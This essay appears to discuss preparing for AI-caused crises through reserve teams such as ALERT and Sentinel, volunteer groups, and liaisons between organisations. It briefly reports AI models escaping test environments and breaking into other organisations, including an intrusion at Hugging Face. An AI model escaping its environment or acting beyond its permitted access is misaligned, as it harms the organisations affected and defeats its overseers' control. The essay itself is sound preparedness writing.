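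The choice of players also shaped the results. RAND lists the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies as sources of its official players, but not FEMA. In the first part of the game, groups that discussed the public wanted to prevent panic, but decades of field research have contradicted the expectation that the public will panic. A disaster manager might have asked how to use the people who would already be helping.

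Two groups discussed what civilians should do, and neither could agree. Some players favoured something like civil defence, in which residents might even destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment that responders needed and make the damage worse. A planner could settle that question in advance far more easily than an adviser could in the second week of a crisis, and could give residents safer work to do. The instructions would also have to reach residents, and one group pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network by then.

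## The case for teams recruited and trained in advance

People who take on a task nobody else is doing in an emergency usually have to build an organisation while the harm is spreading. VaccinateCA's volunteers had worked for a week before they agreed to form a non-profit. A reserve team is supposed to remove that delay, because its organisers have already trained the members together and opened a bank account.

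Much of this preparation is useful whatever the crisis turns out to be. If planners expect an escaped model and a payment processor fails instead, part of their plan is useless, but a group with a lawyer, a payroll and members who have worked together loses much less by guessing wrong. Improvisers tend to succeed with skills and trust they already had, and a recruiter can bring those together instead of hoping that a town has them.

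### Epidemic Forecasting in 2020

The most detailed proposal for such a team came from people who had needed one but didn't have one. In early 2020 Jan Kulveit was working on AI alignment at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected epidemic modellers to serve prestigious clients, such as the American and British authorities, and to leave most of the world's population without usable forecasts. In *What we tried* (2022), he describes spending about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act. He then started a group called Epidemic Forecasting with colleagues and friends from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

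The group built a website that showed how the epidemic might develop in most countries with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. It combined epidemic models with skilled forecasters' estimates of unknowns such as how many people really had the virus. The group soon received more requests for help than it could handle. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium at Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. It turned down many other requests, including one from the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

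Dozens of volunteers also compiled a database of the measures that governments were trying. Another Oxford team, five minutes' walk away, released a similar database at almost the same time. That team had 100 volunteers, so Kulveit's group dropped its own database. The group's analysis of which measures worked was more successful. *Science* accepted it about half a year after the work began, and civil servants in several governments used it.

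Kulveit believes these efforts, together with his advice to the Czech government, made up a large part or even most of what effective altruists achieved against Covid in the first 18 months. He is judging his own work, and confidentiality agreements keep some of it private. An admirer from the same online community thought the project had not made a major difference, such as preventing 10,000 deaths.

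Kulveit and Gavin Leech explained what had held the group back in two essays from 2022, *How we failed* and *Case for emergency response teams*:

- The group was often short of project managers, especially ones who also understood research.
- Its core members knew each other but had never trained together, so they had to sort out differences in management style and commitment during the pandemic.
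- In June 2020 it had almost everything it needed to forecast later waves about three months ahead, but it lacked $100,000 to $500,000. It found an outside funder, but Oxford could not accept the money in a way that allowed the group to hire forecasters in time. The funder could not pay a charity it had not vetted, and vetting would have taken too long and cost too much for a $100,000 donation.
- Academic reviewers objected to estimates that came from forecasters and to survey figures on how much people disliked each restriction. The group cut its comparison of costs and benefits from the paper.

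Kulveit and Leech also blamed donors within their own movement for not filling the gap. The episode is still a good argument for preparation, because a dormant charity with some money in its account would have avoided the trouble with Oxford and the funder, though preparation would have done less to win over the reviewers.

### The ALERT proposal

In April 2022 Kulveit and Leech proposed a standing team as a remedy, the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team (ALERT). Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future, so they worry about very large catastrophes. The main parts of the proposal closely match the difficulties of 2020.

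| Part | Proposal | Difficulty in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservists | 30 to 50 people, each more than 90 percent likely to be able to switch to the work at two days' notice, perhaps in teams of five to ten | A small group had to turn away large clients |
| Legal entity | A dormant institution, perhaps with branches in the United States, the EU and another country, that can hire people and move money | University and funder rules blocked a grant |
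| Managers | More coordinators than the team needs in calm times | Project managers were scarce |
| Exercises | A sprint of 7 to 14 days every year, on a war game, a toy problem or a minor real one | Members had never trained together |
| Trigger | A secretary who watches the world and calls up a team when the risk passes a set threshold | Kulveit spent two weeks trying to persuade others |

Kulveit and Leech considered a full-time team but doubted that the people they most wanted would agree to sit idle between emergencies. They thought academics, consultants, self-employed people and doctoral students whose supervisors agreed could more easily drop their work. A reserve team would need to cover medicine, machine learning, policy, law and the media, among other fields.

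Kulveit and Leech gave pandemics and a massive geomagnetic storm as good cases for ALERT, but left out relief after local natural disasters because other organisations already specialise in it. In an AI-caused crisis, their reservists would therefore have advised officials and analysed data, and other people would have distributed food.

The trigger for activating ALERT was the least settled part of the plan. The essay proposes a clearly specified and relatively low risk threshold, but also a high bar for activation. If the team responds to every alarm, its members and their employers will soon lose patience, but if it waits for certainty, it loses its head start. Calling members up in stages would ease the problem. The organisers later gave an example in which a minor investigation of the Russian threat to Ukraine in December 2021 would have grown into full forecasting of nuclear risk by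 the end of January.

### From ALERT to Sentinel

By October 2022 the organisers had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and were far along in hiring a director. They were also counting on a grant from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose leaders supported effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed that November and never paid. Other funders declined to provide $200,000 to $500,000, and the project lapsed.

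Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had taken part in Epidemic Forecasting, revived it on a smaller scale. He and a colleague had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed that they had not helped enough people get out. In his appeal to donors on Manifund, *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, he argued that a reserve team is more valuable the more surprising the future turns out to be. Leech wrote in support that he had personally verified a lot of demand from institutions and volunteers. Joel Becker, who offered $5,000, worried that the team might raise an alarm and get no response.

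The new project, Sentinel, never received the list of candidate reservists. The old project instead wrote to the candidates and asked them to sign up again, and most did not, according to Sentinel's own history. Sempere began with about five reservists in March 2024, and the team later grew to nine. His forecasters warned of Iran's attack on Israel that spring a week before it happened and again the day before. Some of the reserve team met, and the team learned how to convene faster but took no action. Sempere wrote afterwards that he felt much better about the group's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than about its ability to do anything about it.

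Some supporters suggested that Sentinel should only forecast and leave the response to others. In the *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024), Sempere and his co-founder Rai Sur replied that a team attached to forecasters can act sooner, perhaps by a day or more, and can recruit people with the right skills as a danger grows. They also thought emergency professionals might be too sceptical of speculative risks. They acknowledged that the response part of their work was unproven.

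A year later the founders, posting as rai and NunoSempere, gave up the fixed reserve team, which they called "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". They still wanted people to commit themselves before a crisis. But volunteers would now sign up through an open alert system that asked about their skills and contacts, so that the founders no longer had to recruit each person themselves. They priced the emergency work in four parts:

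- $130,000 to build the alert system and run it for a year
- $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response
- $100,000 for a fund that could pay out within 24 hours
- $45,000 for three drills

That comes to $425,000. Sentinel then had about $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted, and none of it was for emergency response.

In March 2026 Sentinel still described itself as both a foresight team and an emergency response team. Its forecasting side was clearly active, since Sentinel published briefs on global risks almost every week from January to mid-June. But anyone relying on that description alone could easily overestimate how many people are ready to act.

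No ALERT or Sentinel team ever carried out a response, so this history is weak evidence of how reserve teams perform in action. It is better evidence of whether such a team can survive until it is needed. The budget was small by the standards of emergency services, but donors have to pay it every year for a benefit they may never see. The open system also lacks much of what made ALERT a team. Someone who ticks a box marked "network security" has not promised to come within two days and has never worked with the other volunteers, so somebody would have to check and organise the sign-ups during the crisis.

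### Expanding organisations and neighbourhood teams

Other organisations, including expanding organisations such as Red Cross chapters, have kept reserves for much longer. The American Red Cross has a federal mandate to respond to domestic disasters, so its volunteers can turn up at a shelter without first explaining who they are, whereas ALERT would have had to earn that recognition.

A Red Cross chapter also knows roughly what it will have to do. People who have lost their homes need beds and meals whether the cause was a hurricane or a tornado, so volunteers can learn the work on small events and repeat it on large ones. *The Functioning of Expanding Organizations in Community Disasters*, a 1968 monograph from the Disaster Research Center, deals mainly with widely destructive events that give little warning, such as earthquakes and tornadoes. A cyberattack could come with as little warning,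 but it might require no shelters. The chapter would still have its staff, volunteers and buildings, and could use the buildings to provide information or hot meals.

Community Emergency Response Teams are groups of residents trained to help their neighbours until professionals arrive. The Los Angeles fire department started the scheme in 1985, and the federal government took it nationwide in 1993. Volunteers take a course of about 20 hours that covers first aid, small fires, light search and rescue, and how to organise a team. Firefighters know what training these volunteers have had, which answers part of their objection to spontaneous volunteers.

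In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (September 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, argued for something similar to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. American disaster relief has long relied on unaffected regions helping the stricken one. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, leaving too little outside aid, so communities would have to help themselves as far as possible. Franco pointed to the civil defence programmes of Sweden and Taiwan. He proposed training neighbourhood volunteers in first aid, search and rescue, and survival, and stockpiling medicine, fuel, food and water locally.

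The argument about outside aid is persuasive and applies to any crisis wide enough to count as a catastrophe. The training list fits an AI-caused crisis less well. Search and rescue would matter if an attack caused explosions or crashes, but after a payments failure volunteers would more often need to check on people who depend on electrical medical equipment, carry messages, or help shopkeepers record sales on credit. Franco covers some of this elsewhere by advising households to store cash and hospitals to prepare for working with impaired computers. He gives no costs for the training and no evidence that it would improve a response.

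### How Humanity Road stayed in practice

ALERT's founders hoped that one exercise a year would keep their team ready. Humanity Road, a volunteer group that collects and checks information about disasters online, relied instead on responding to real events all the time. It grew out of the online volunteers who came together after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, and it became a non-profit that April.

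Kate Starbird worked inside the group for more than 16 months while she studied it. In *Working & Sustaining the Virtual "Disaster Desk"* (2013), she and Leysia Palen describe a core of six volunteers who worked both during and between disasters, within an active membership that had grown to about 20. In 2011, four volunteers besides the two leaders each responded to more than 30 events, and three of the four reported over 1,000 hours of service. Between events, members sent out ready-made safety messages, met monthly by conference call and talked in a chat room called the Café. They also kept a checklist of what to do in an emergency and revised it after responses.

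The group's response to an earthquake in Peru on 28 October 2011 illustrates the value of a core of experienced members. Ten minutes after the earthquake struck at 1:56 p.m., a volunteer posted the official notice in the group's chat window for urgent events. Experienced members worked with hardly any instructions, checking for tsunami warnings and announcing which tool each was using. When less experienced volunteers arrived and asked what to do, a leader began assigning jobs and pointed them to the checklist. But by about 2:50 p.m. the window was so crowded that people were repeating some tasks and forgetting others.

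At 2:57 the other leader, Catherine Graham, opened a shared document with a row for each kind of information, such as emergency numbers and nearby airports. Volunteers soon began writing their names beside the rows they were working on, and new arrivals looked for gaps to fill. Within ten minutes seven people were working in the document, and the chat rooms had gone quiet. The group later used the same method whenever several volunteers were reporting.

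Humanity Road could therefore have the benefits of both a reserve team and spontaneous volunteers. Six people kept the skills and procedures, and strangers could join for an afternoon and still be useful. A reserve team of 30 to 50 might do better to train its members as the core of a larger group than to do all the work themselves.

The earthquake did relatively little damage, and Starbird and Palen studied how the group organised itself, not whether its information helped anyone. Starbird was also a volunteer in the group, which gave her unusual access but may have made her more sympathetic to it. The group relied on a handful of people doing the equivalent of a half-time job unpaid.

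### Availability and fading skills

ALERT's figure of 90 percent would be each reservist's own forecast. If 40 reservists each had a 90 percent chance of being free, and their reasons for staying away were unrelated, about 36 would come and a turnout below 30 would be very rare. In an AI-caused crisis, their reasons would often be the same. A team would want security engineers and people who know how banks and power grids work, and their employers would need them most during a widespread cyberattack. Quarantelli found that staff seldom abandon important posts, which helps a power company but makes it harder for a team to borrow its engineers.

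Sentinel tried to avoid this conflict by recruiting what its *Emergency response team* calls "capable strays", independent people without a conventional job who can drop everything. They would be more likely to come, but someone outside banking may not know a bank's current systems or have permission to touch them. A sensible compromise would be to keep a team of people who can leave their work and a separate list of specialists who stay at their posts but agree to take a call. Kulveit and Leech had already suggested a longer private list of people willing to lend their expertise.

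Skills and commitment also fade between emergencies. A yearly exercise of 7 to 14 days for 30 to 50 people would take 210 to 700 working days in total, which is a heavy demand on people with jobs. Most of ALERT's candidates dropped out when the new organisers asked them to register again, which suggests that expressing interest can be a weak sign of commitment. However, they had never trained together and the project had changed its leader, so trained reservists might well be more likely to stay.

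Responding to frequent small emergencies is probably the best remedy, and AI has begun to cause them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations from a test environment. A reserve team could practise on incidents like these by working out from public reports who was affected, what they needed to know and who should have told them. It could also help small organisations during ordinary outages. This work would maintain the team's skills and introduce its members to people they might need in a larger crisis.

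### Legitimacy

A team can be ready within two days and still be refused access. Humanity Road faced a milder version of this problem. Starbird and Palen thought that in most cases victims and professional responders did not know such groups existed. The group built formal relationships with emergency managers and in July 2012 renamed its "event diaries" "situation reports", partly to match the language that official responders use. It could still do most of its work without permission because it used public information, but a team that wanted to inspect a bank's servers would need the bank's permission.

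Kulveit and Leech wanted ALERT to keep an up-to-date record of members' contacts among officials, funders and regulators. Personal contacts helped Kulveit in the Czech Republic, where he served on a small committee that designed a system for adjusting Covid restrictions to the level of risk. But the country changed its health minister four times, and the ministers varied greatly in how much outside advice they wanted. A team that depends on knowing one minister could quickly lose its standing if that minister were replaced. Government rapid-response teams, which Chatham House has proposed, would start with official authority.

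The public may also ask who gave a private team the right to act. ALERT's money and leaders came from a movement with strong opinions about AI, and even a sympathetic reader of Sempere's appeal advised him to drop the longtermist label. Sempere and an early collaborator, Nathaniel Cooke, parted partly because Cooke wanted to make decisions democratically and Sempere preferred rapid delegation. Delegation is faster in an emergency, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust an unelected group. The team could address some of these concerns long before a crisis by publishing rules on what it may do, who can stop it and who pays for it.

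### A team chosen for the wrong crisis

Recruiters have to decide whom they need before they know what will happen. In October 2022 ALERT's board was strong on biological risks and AI, but its organisers were still looking for someone who knew geopolitics. Sentinel's team was then called up for its first real crisis over missile strikes in the Middle East, where a handful of private citizens could do little to help. The organisers had planned for surprises by keeping a stream for dangers outside AI, biology and nuclear weapons, but this meant only that they would notice an unexpected crisis, not necessarily that they could do anything about it.

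Defenders of reserve teams can fairly reply that many tasks recur in every crisis. Somebody has to collect reports, check them, build a website, move money and find the person who can make a decision. Kulveit and Leech wanted people who could learn anything fast and, for the same reason, a surplus of managers. Humanity Road went further and did roughly the same job in every disaster, so it was seldom badly matched to the event. Language was a greater problem. Three Brazilian recruits allowed it to help for several weeks after floods and mudslides near Rio de Janeiro in 2011, but it had little success with flooding in Bangkok.

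An AI-caused crisis could also cut off the tools these teams rely on. Humanity Road worked through Skype, Google Docs and Twitter, and Sentinel's planned alerts would go out by text message, telephone, email and messaging apps. An attack that shut down the phone and internet networks would prevent the teams from being called up. Franco recommends the military practice of preparing a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method for every essential system. A reserve team's emergency method could be a rule that needs no message, such as meeting at a named library at noon if the phones have been dead for a day. That works only for people who live near each other, which is a reason to build local teams rather than one scattered around the world.

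### What the team would do

The reservists' most basic task would be to find out what was happening and tell people. They could keep a public page listing which banks, pharmacies and water systems were working, with the time of each report. They could also review technical evidence for officials who lacked the time or training. Kulveit and Leech's model for this was RAMP, a group of British academics who reviewed hundreds of Covid papers within days of their release.

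Some jobs would need AI specialists. Sempere and Sur imagined someone using AI to persuade people on a huge scale, for example by spreading rumours that empty a city. Their reservists would first work out whether software could tell the AI's messages from human ones and, if so, pay engineers to build it. They would study small early tests of the campaign to work out who was behind it and whom it would target next. Once the campaign was under way, they would ask people which arguments they had met, because a message that persuades many people may fail once they know a particular fact. Every step is uncertain, and detecting the AI's messages with software may prove impossible. Where a capable organisation already existed, the team would mainly try to get it to act sooner.

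Reservists could also prepare policy for the days after an incident. Kulveit and Leech observed that in a crisis politicians consider ideas they would normally dismiss, and that the resulting rules can last for decades, such as the requirement that airline passengers take off their shoes. Executives at AI companies are already briefing members of Congress with such a moment in mind, so a legislator with no other draft available may well use theirs.

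People who worry about AI disagree about what the prepared policy should be. Some fear that a shocked government would strictly limit the release of AI products while letting companies keep training stronger models in private. Others reply that such limits would reduce revenue and investment, and so slow training too. The first group answers that the public would then learn less from the mistakes of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. Legislators are unlikely to settle that argument well in the week after a blackout. A team could work through it beforehand and publish several draft measures, stating the evidence each would need, its likely costs and when it would lapse.

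The people who write those drafts should not also investigate the incident. An investigator who has spent three years preparing a ban on a certain kind of model has reason to blame that kind of model, and officials would have reason to doubt the finding even if it was correct.

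## The case for liaisons and standing ties between organisations

A reserve team may work out within hours how an attack is spreading, but the finding is useless until someone who runs the affected systems takes the team's call. The case for liaisons is that a response goes better when the people in it already know one another, or at least know whom to call. Researchers call anyone who carries information between organisations a boundary spanner, whether or not that person is an appointed liaison.

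Liaisons and standing ties require less agreement than a chain of command, because each organisation keeps its own authority and only has to respond when another contacts it. Like a reserve team's training, the contacts are useful whatever the crisis.

### Knowing who knows what

Psychologists use the idea of transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, to explain why familiarity between people is valuable. In a long marriage, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other when the car needs a service, so each only has to remember whom to ask. Similarly, a good hospital ward needs people who have different expertise, trust each other's expertise and know how to combine it.

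Strangers lack all of this. Majchrzak, Jarvenpaa and Hollingshead (2007), in *Coordinating Expertise Among Emergent Groups Responding to Disasters*, argued that the theory needs three changes to fit groups that form during a disaster. It has to allow for a different role for expertise in assigning tasks, for members who cannot check each other's credentials, and for different ways of coordinating what members know. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much time strangers lose.

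Strangers can work together without prior ties when they can judge each other's work by watching. At the evacuees' centre in San Diego in 1970, a volunteer who had got people to queue went on to make the decisions. Nobody needed to see his qualifications, because bystanders could see whether evacuees were being registered properly. A bank cannot judge a stranger's repair of a payment server this way, because a mistake may not show until the server fails again. A liaison who has already worked with the stranger can vouch for them when the bank has no time to check.

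### The arithmetic of contacts

The 346 organisations at the Nanticoke fire could have formed 346 × 345 ÷ 2 = 59,685 pairs, but 345 links are enough to connect them all if one organisation acts as a hub in touch with all the others. The drawback is that the whole network then depends on the hub.

| Arrangement | Links needed | If a hub fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation knows every other | 59,685 | There is no hub to lose |
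| One hub | 345 | Nobody can reach anybody |
| Two hubs, each linked to everyone | 689 | The other hub still reaches everyone |
| Ten hubs, one for each sector, all linked to each other | 381 | About 34 organisations lose contact |

A single hub may also be too slow. If it spent five minutes on the phone with each organisation, one round of calls would take almost 29 hours. Ten hubs, each calling its own members, could finish in under three hours. After the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian agencies adopted a similar structure, with a lead agency for each sector, such as shelter, health or telecommunications.

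Standing ties would take a modest amount of staff time. If one person from each of the 346 organisations joined an hour-long call every month, the calls would take about 4,150 hours a year, or roughly 520 working days. That is within the range estimated for ALERT's annual exercise. But the time would be spread across 346 employers, at a day and a half each, so no single donor would have to keep funding it.

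### Evidence from wildfires

The most direct evidence that familiarity helps comes from three large wildfires in the western United States. In *Communication under Fire*, Nowell and Steelman (2015) mapped who communicated with whom during the fires and compared this with how well the responders had known each other before. Those who already knew each other communicated more often and reported fewer problems. Familiarity mattered more than belonging to the same kind of organisation or doing the same kind of job.

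People in similar roles who had never met reported the most problems, even more than strangers in different roles. The Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Communication Under Fire* (2016), a summary of the study for practitioners, suggests that people in similar jobs assume they understand each other. Two security engineers from different banks might both say a server is "isolated" and mean different things, whereas an engineer talking to a city official would expect to have to explain the term.

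The responders were rating their own communication, and people may give higher ratings to colleagues they like. Nowell and Steelman also measured how well people communicated, not how much the fires destroyed. Their study is still better evidence than most in this field, because it compares pairs of people within the same fire.

It is hard to choose the right liaison in advance. Before the 2013 fire season, Faas, Velez and colleagues asked local officials and response agencies in four north-western states whom they would want as a go-between in a large fire, then found out who had done the job in 21 fires (*Patterns of preference and practice*, 2017). About half of the choices made beforehand fitted the idea that people prefer go-betweens similar to themselves, but this preference did not predict whom they used during the fires. This may be because some of the obvious choices, such as fire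 chiefs, are too busy fighting the fire. A bank or power company should therefore probably choose a liaison who will not also be repairing its systems.

### Evidence from terrorist attacks

*Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) mapped who spoke to whom by radio in the first hours of the disaster on 11 September 2001. It used 17 transcripts, with 15,830 transmissions, released by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, whose police and building staff worked at the World Trade Center. The study counted people as coordinators if they were in the top tenth of their network both for the number of people they spoke to and for how often they linked others.

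About 87 percent of these coordinators had no formal coordinating role, such as dispatcher or desk operator, largely because only about five percent of the people on the radio had one. Those who did were nearly three times as likely as everyone else to become coordinators (24.7 percent compared with 8.5 percent), so the 87 percent figure doesn't count against appointing liaisons.

The work was often simple. When an order came to stop all traffic into New York, for example, the Lincoln Tunnel desk called another unit to check that it had heard. Each network in the study covered a single radio channel, which usually belonged to one unit, so the figures mostly describe coordination within organisations. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts also had no data on how well the units performed.

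Naim Kapucu studied the response to the September 11 attacks in New York and concluded in *Interagency Communication Networks During Emergencies* (2006) that agencies need to build strong communication with each other before a disaster. In *Coordinated Response to Man-Made and Natural Disasters* (2007), he credited established networks with keeping the response effective after the city lost its emergency operations centre. Defenders of formal planning can credit the same success to the city's earlier exercises.

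The response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings raises the same difficulty. *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?* attributes its speed to long-term planning, frequent contact between organisations through training and exercises, and an integrated communication system. Because Boston had all three, the case cannot show how much the contacts would have achieved without the plans.

Peter Denning, a computer scientist, wrote about relief networks after the 2004 tsunami and Hurricane Katrina. According to the P2P Foundation's *Collaboration in the Absence of Authority*, he found that the quality of the response depended on the network that came together, not on planning or equipment. But those networks formed in a hurry after the disasters, so his finding does not show that the ties have to exist beforehand.

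### One good contact

A group outside government may need only one link to an official body. Green, Neal and Quarantelli, in *Disaster-Related Emergent Citizen Groups*, examined 12 of 50 citizens' groups the Disaster Research Center had studied. Most of the 12 had formed to prevent a hazard or recover from one, for example to block a hazardous waste site or get a flood defence rebuilt.

One important contact was usually enough for a group to succeed, although Green and colleagues had expected groups to do better if they got information from three sources: local government, the civil defence agency and the body responsible for the particular hazard. Seven groups had reached their goals and four more seemed likely to. The one that failed had links to two of the three sources, and the two with links to all three were stuck in long delays. Green and colleagues thought that having so many contacts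 had blurred who was responsible for what. It is also possible that groups in difficulty went looking for more contacts.

A citizen group's most important contact was usually the agency responsible for the hazard, such as a state environmental agency, and never the civil defence office. By analogy, a volunteer group in a payments failure might get more help from one person at a bank regulator than from the city's emergency managers. Many groups already had informal contacts of this kind. Quarantelli (1983) reported in *Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster Preparedness and Recovery Activities* that sympathetic officials and technical experts often helped groups without joining them, and that information and access to key people mattered far more than money.

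These groups campaigned for months or years, so they are an imperfect guide to an emergency that lasts days. Another finding is that groups came into conflict with other organisations only where the hazard was technological and the place was urban. One explanation is that people can blame a company for a technological disaster but not for a flood. In an AI-caused crisis, a developer's liaison would often be talking to people who hold the developer responsible for their losses.

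### The Digital Humanitarian Network

After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, online volunteer groups such as Humanity Road could map damage and sort messages, but many established relief organisations did not know how to use them. In late 2011, volunteers and United Nations staff set up the Digital Humanitarian Network as a standing liaison between the two. An agency could ask the network for help (an "activation"), and the network would find suitable volunteer groups.

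The Digital Humanitarian Network handled several of these requests. According to its *After Action Reports Archive*, volunteers reviewed existing data for the 2017 overview of humanitarian needs in Libya. The network also reported on its work after Hurricane Matthew struck Haiti, and one volunteer served for six months as its coordinator for Nepal.

In August 2019 Andrej Verity, a UN official who had helped to set up the Digital Humanitarian Network (DHN), announced that he had removed activation from its website. *Simplifying the DHN site & removing explicit Activation aspect* (Verity, 2019) gives three reasons: relief organisations had hired their own digital staff, volunteer groups had matured and formed lasting partnerships, and new groups with funding had appeared. Verity wrote that the founders had hoped from the start that the need for the network would decline. The head of another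 volunteer organisation called this a major success in reply.

The network may well have been a success. A liaison has done its job if the organisations it introduces go on to work together directly. But the people judging the network had run it or belonged to it, and they gave no count of requests that went unanswered. Lasting partnerships also don't help a volunteer group that forms later and has no partner. The Digital Humanitarian Network's *History & Today* still offers to introduce newcomers to relief organisations, but when Verity made his announcement, the contact address forwarded messages only to him and one other person.

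### Proposals for AI

Chatham House wants governments and companies to build several kinds of standing ties before an AI crisis:

- **Experts and policymakers.** Technical specialists from different countries already meet to discuss AI safety, and governments would use these meetings and personal contacts in an emergency.
- **Governments.** Decision-makers would have private back-channels like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis.
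- **Companies.** AI developers would open emergency channels to their governments, and the channels would extend to firms in energy, mining and telecommunications.
- **Rapid-response teams.** The international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would host technical teams that work across borders.

The teams would serve as a reserve by diagnosing the threat and as a liaison by helping governments coordinate. Chatham House compares them with the medical experts the World Health Organization convenes during outbreaks, and suggests starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. That is realistic, but it would leave out China, whose help the players in RAND's exercises wanted when they learned that a rogue agent was loose. Governments would have to reach China through the back-channels. Open multilateral talks would be too slow during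 the emergency, though Chatham House thinks they can give countries a common vocabulary beforehand.

A simpler proposal is for every government to appoint an AI emergency contact point, an official with the authority to act whom other governments can reach at any hour. Each of the 193 UN member states would need a list of only 192 numbers. However, the officials on the list would be strangers in similar jobs, the combination that caused the most trouble in the wildfires. Regular test calls and joint exercises for the same officials would help.

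The United States has already tried something similar for cybersecurity. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, describes the agency's Joint Cyber Defence Collaborative in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). The Collaborative brought together technology companies, AI laboratories, infrastructure operators and officials to share information about threats and plan joint defences. She calls it imperfect but says it showed that fierce competitors will cooperate when the government convenes them with a clear purpose. She thinks it lacked "cadence and consequence", meaning regular meetings and someone obliged to act on the results.

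She therefore proposes an AI risks council, where leading laboratories and senior security officials would meet weekly to review incidents and near misses. Its classified assessment would go to one White House official with the authority to order tests, convene an emergency response or raise the gravest risks with the president.

Easterly was judging a programme she had overseen, and did not describe an attack it had stopped. But the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face supports her argument. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that they were its own. A contact at OpenAI would have helped only if Hugging Face had known to call OpenAI. A hub that asked every laboratory at once to check its logs might have found the source sooner.

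However, the council's membership would be narrower than the Collaborative's. It would include laboratories and intelligence officials, but Easterly does not mention utilities, banks or cities. A water department official could not read a classified assessment, so someone would have to turn it into instructions the department could use.

### Staff turnover

Ties between organisations depend on individuals who know each other, and those individuals change jobs. If one contact in five left each year, only about a quarter of the original pairs would still have both people in place after three years. Turnover could be worse in politics, as Jan Kulveit found with Czech health ministers during the pandemic.

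Organisations can reduce the damage caused by a liaison's departure by making the role a permanent post with a deputy and having the outgoing liaison introduce their successor. The successor would inherit the telephone number and files, but not the experience of working through an emergency with their counterparts, so the new liaison and those counterparts would need exercises of their own.

### Unknown newcomers

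Standing ties mainly help the people who already have them, as the unequal relief in Port-au-Prince after the 2010 earthquake showed. VaccinateCA formed overnight, so an official contact list drawn up the week before could not have included it.

After the 2013 Boston bombing, the agencies that had trained together coordinated quickly. Meanwhile, people online were searching through photographs and videos of the bombing. *The Crisis of Designing for Disaster*, by LaLone, Toups Dugas and Semaan, reports that these searchers sent the FBI and police a flood of information that investigators were unprepared for. The agencies' good ties with each other did not give them a way to deal with the public.

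A network of liaisons could avoid this if some of its members were assigned to receive strangers, as the crisis team in Mayschoß received them at its evening meeting. The response to an AI-caused crisis would need a similar public entry point, with people who could test an offer of technical help or find somebody to vouch for the person making it.

### Dependence on companies' goodwill

Chatham House acknowledges that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and asks them to share whatever has no implications for national security or competition. In a serious crisis, the most useful facts, such as how a model got out and which weakness it exploited, would often have implications for both and so fall outside this request.

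Easterly's evidence that competitors cooperate comes mostly from threats by outside attackers. The Conficker Working Group, in which rival firms worked together against a computer worm, was also a response to an outside attack. A developer whose own model has caused the harm is in a different position, because anything its liaison says could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The engineer whom officials know and trust might want to help, but the company's lawyers might have told them to say nothing. Reporting laws such as California's can force the company to send a first notice, but officials would still need quick answers to their follow-up questions. A legal duty to cooperate, with some protection for the people who answer, would therefore be a sensible addition to personal ties.

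### Tools that nobody used

LaLone and colleagues judge that almost every software tool built for emergency managers, or to help them work with emergent groups of volunteers, has failed completely or never come into regular use. They blame designers who knew little about emergency management. American agencies can adopt a new tool only if it fits the procedures of the Incident Command System, and the networks that most apps need are usually overloaded or down in a disaster. Many emergency managers still rely on ordinary telephone calls.

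LaLone and colleagues do not count the tools they have in mind, so "almost every" is their judgement as researchers in the field. Their claim also does not apply to ordinary software that people already know. Humanity Road coordinated well in a shared online document, and the winegrowers of Mayschoß used their harvest chat groups.

Other researchers had advised designers to watch which tools emergent groups adopt and then support those. LaLone and colleagues prefer to start with what emergency managers can already use, and surveyed 126 people in and around the profession to learn what that is. Both approaches build on existing habits, which is also the safest course for a liaison network. Its members could keep a printed list of names, numbers and street addresses, and call each other often enough to catch outdated entries.

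## Whether findings from floods and earthquakes apply to an AI-caused crisis

The evidence for liaisons comes mostly from wildfires and terrorist attacks, and the evidence on volunteers and agencies comes mostly from floods, earthquakes and storms. An AI-caused crisis might damage no buildings and have no physical site where helpers could gather. Researchers have not yet had a large AI-caused crisis to study, so the best way to judge an older finding is to ask what produced it and whether those conditions would also hold in such a crisis.

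### Stopping the system and helping the people

Suppose an AI agent has got into the computers that process a region's card payments. Engineers have to find the agent, cut off its access and make sure no copy is still running. Meanwhile, people in the region need food, medicine and reliable news, however well the engineers are doing. The response therefore has two layers: stopping the AI system (containment) and helping the people affected (relief).

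| | Containment | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical tasks** | Isolating servers, cancelling passwords, tracing copies | Distributing food and cash, checking on patients, passing on warnings |
| **Who can do it** | The developer, network operators, security engineers, regulators with legal powers | Neighbours, shops, churches, city departments, the Red Cross |
| **Where they work** | Anywhere with access to the systems | Wherever the affected people are |
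| **Closest earlier evidence** | Computer viruses, epidemics, chemical accidents | Floods, earthquakes, storms |

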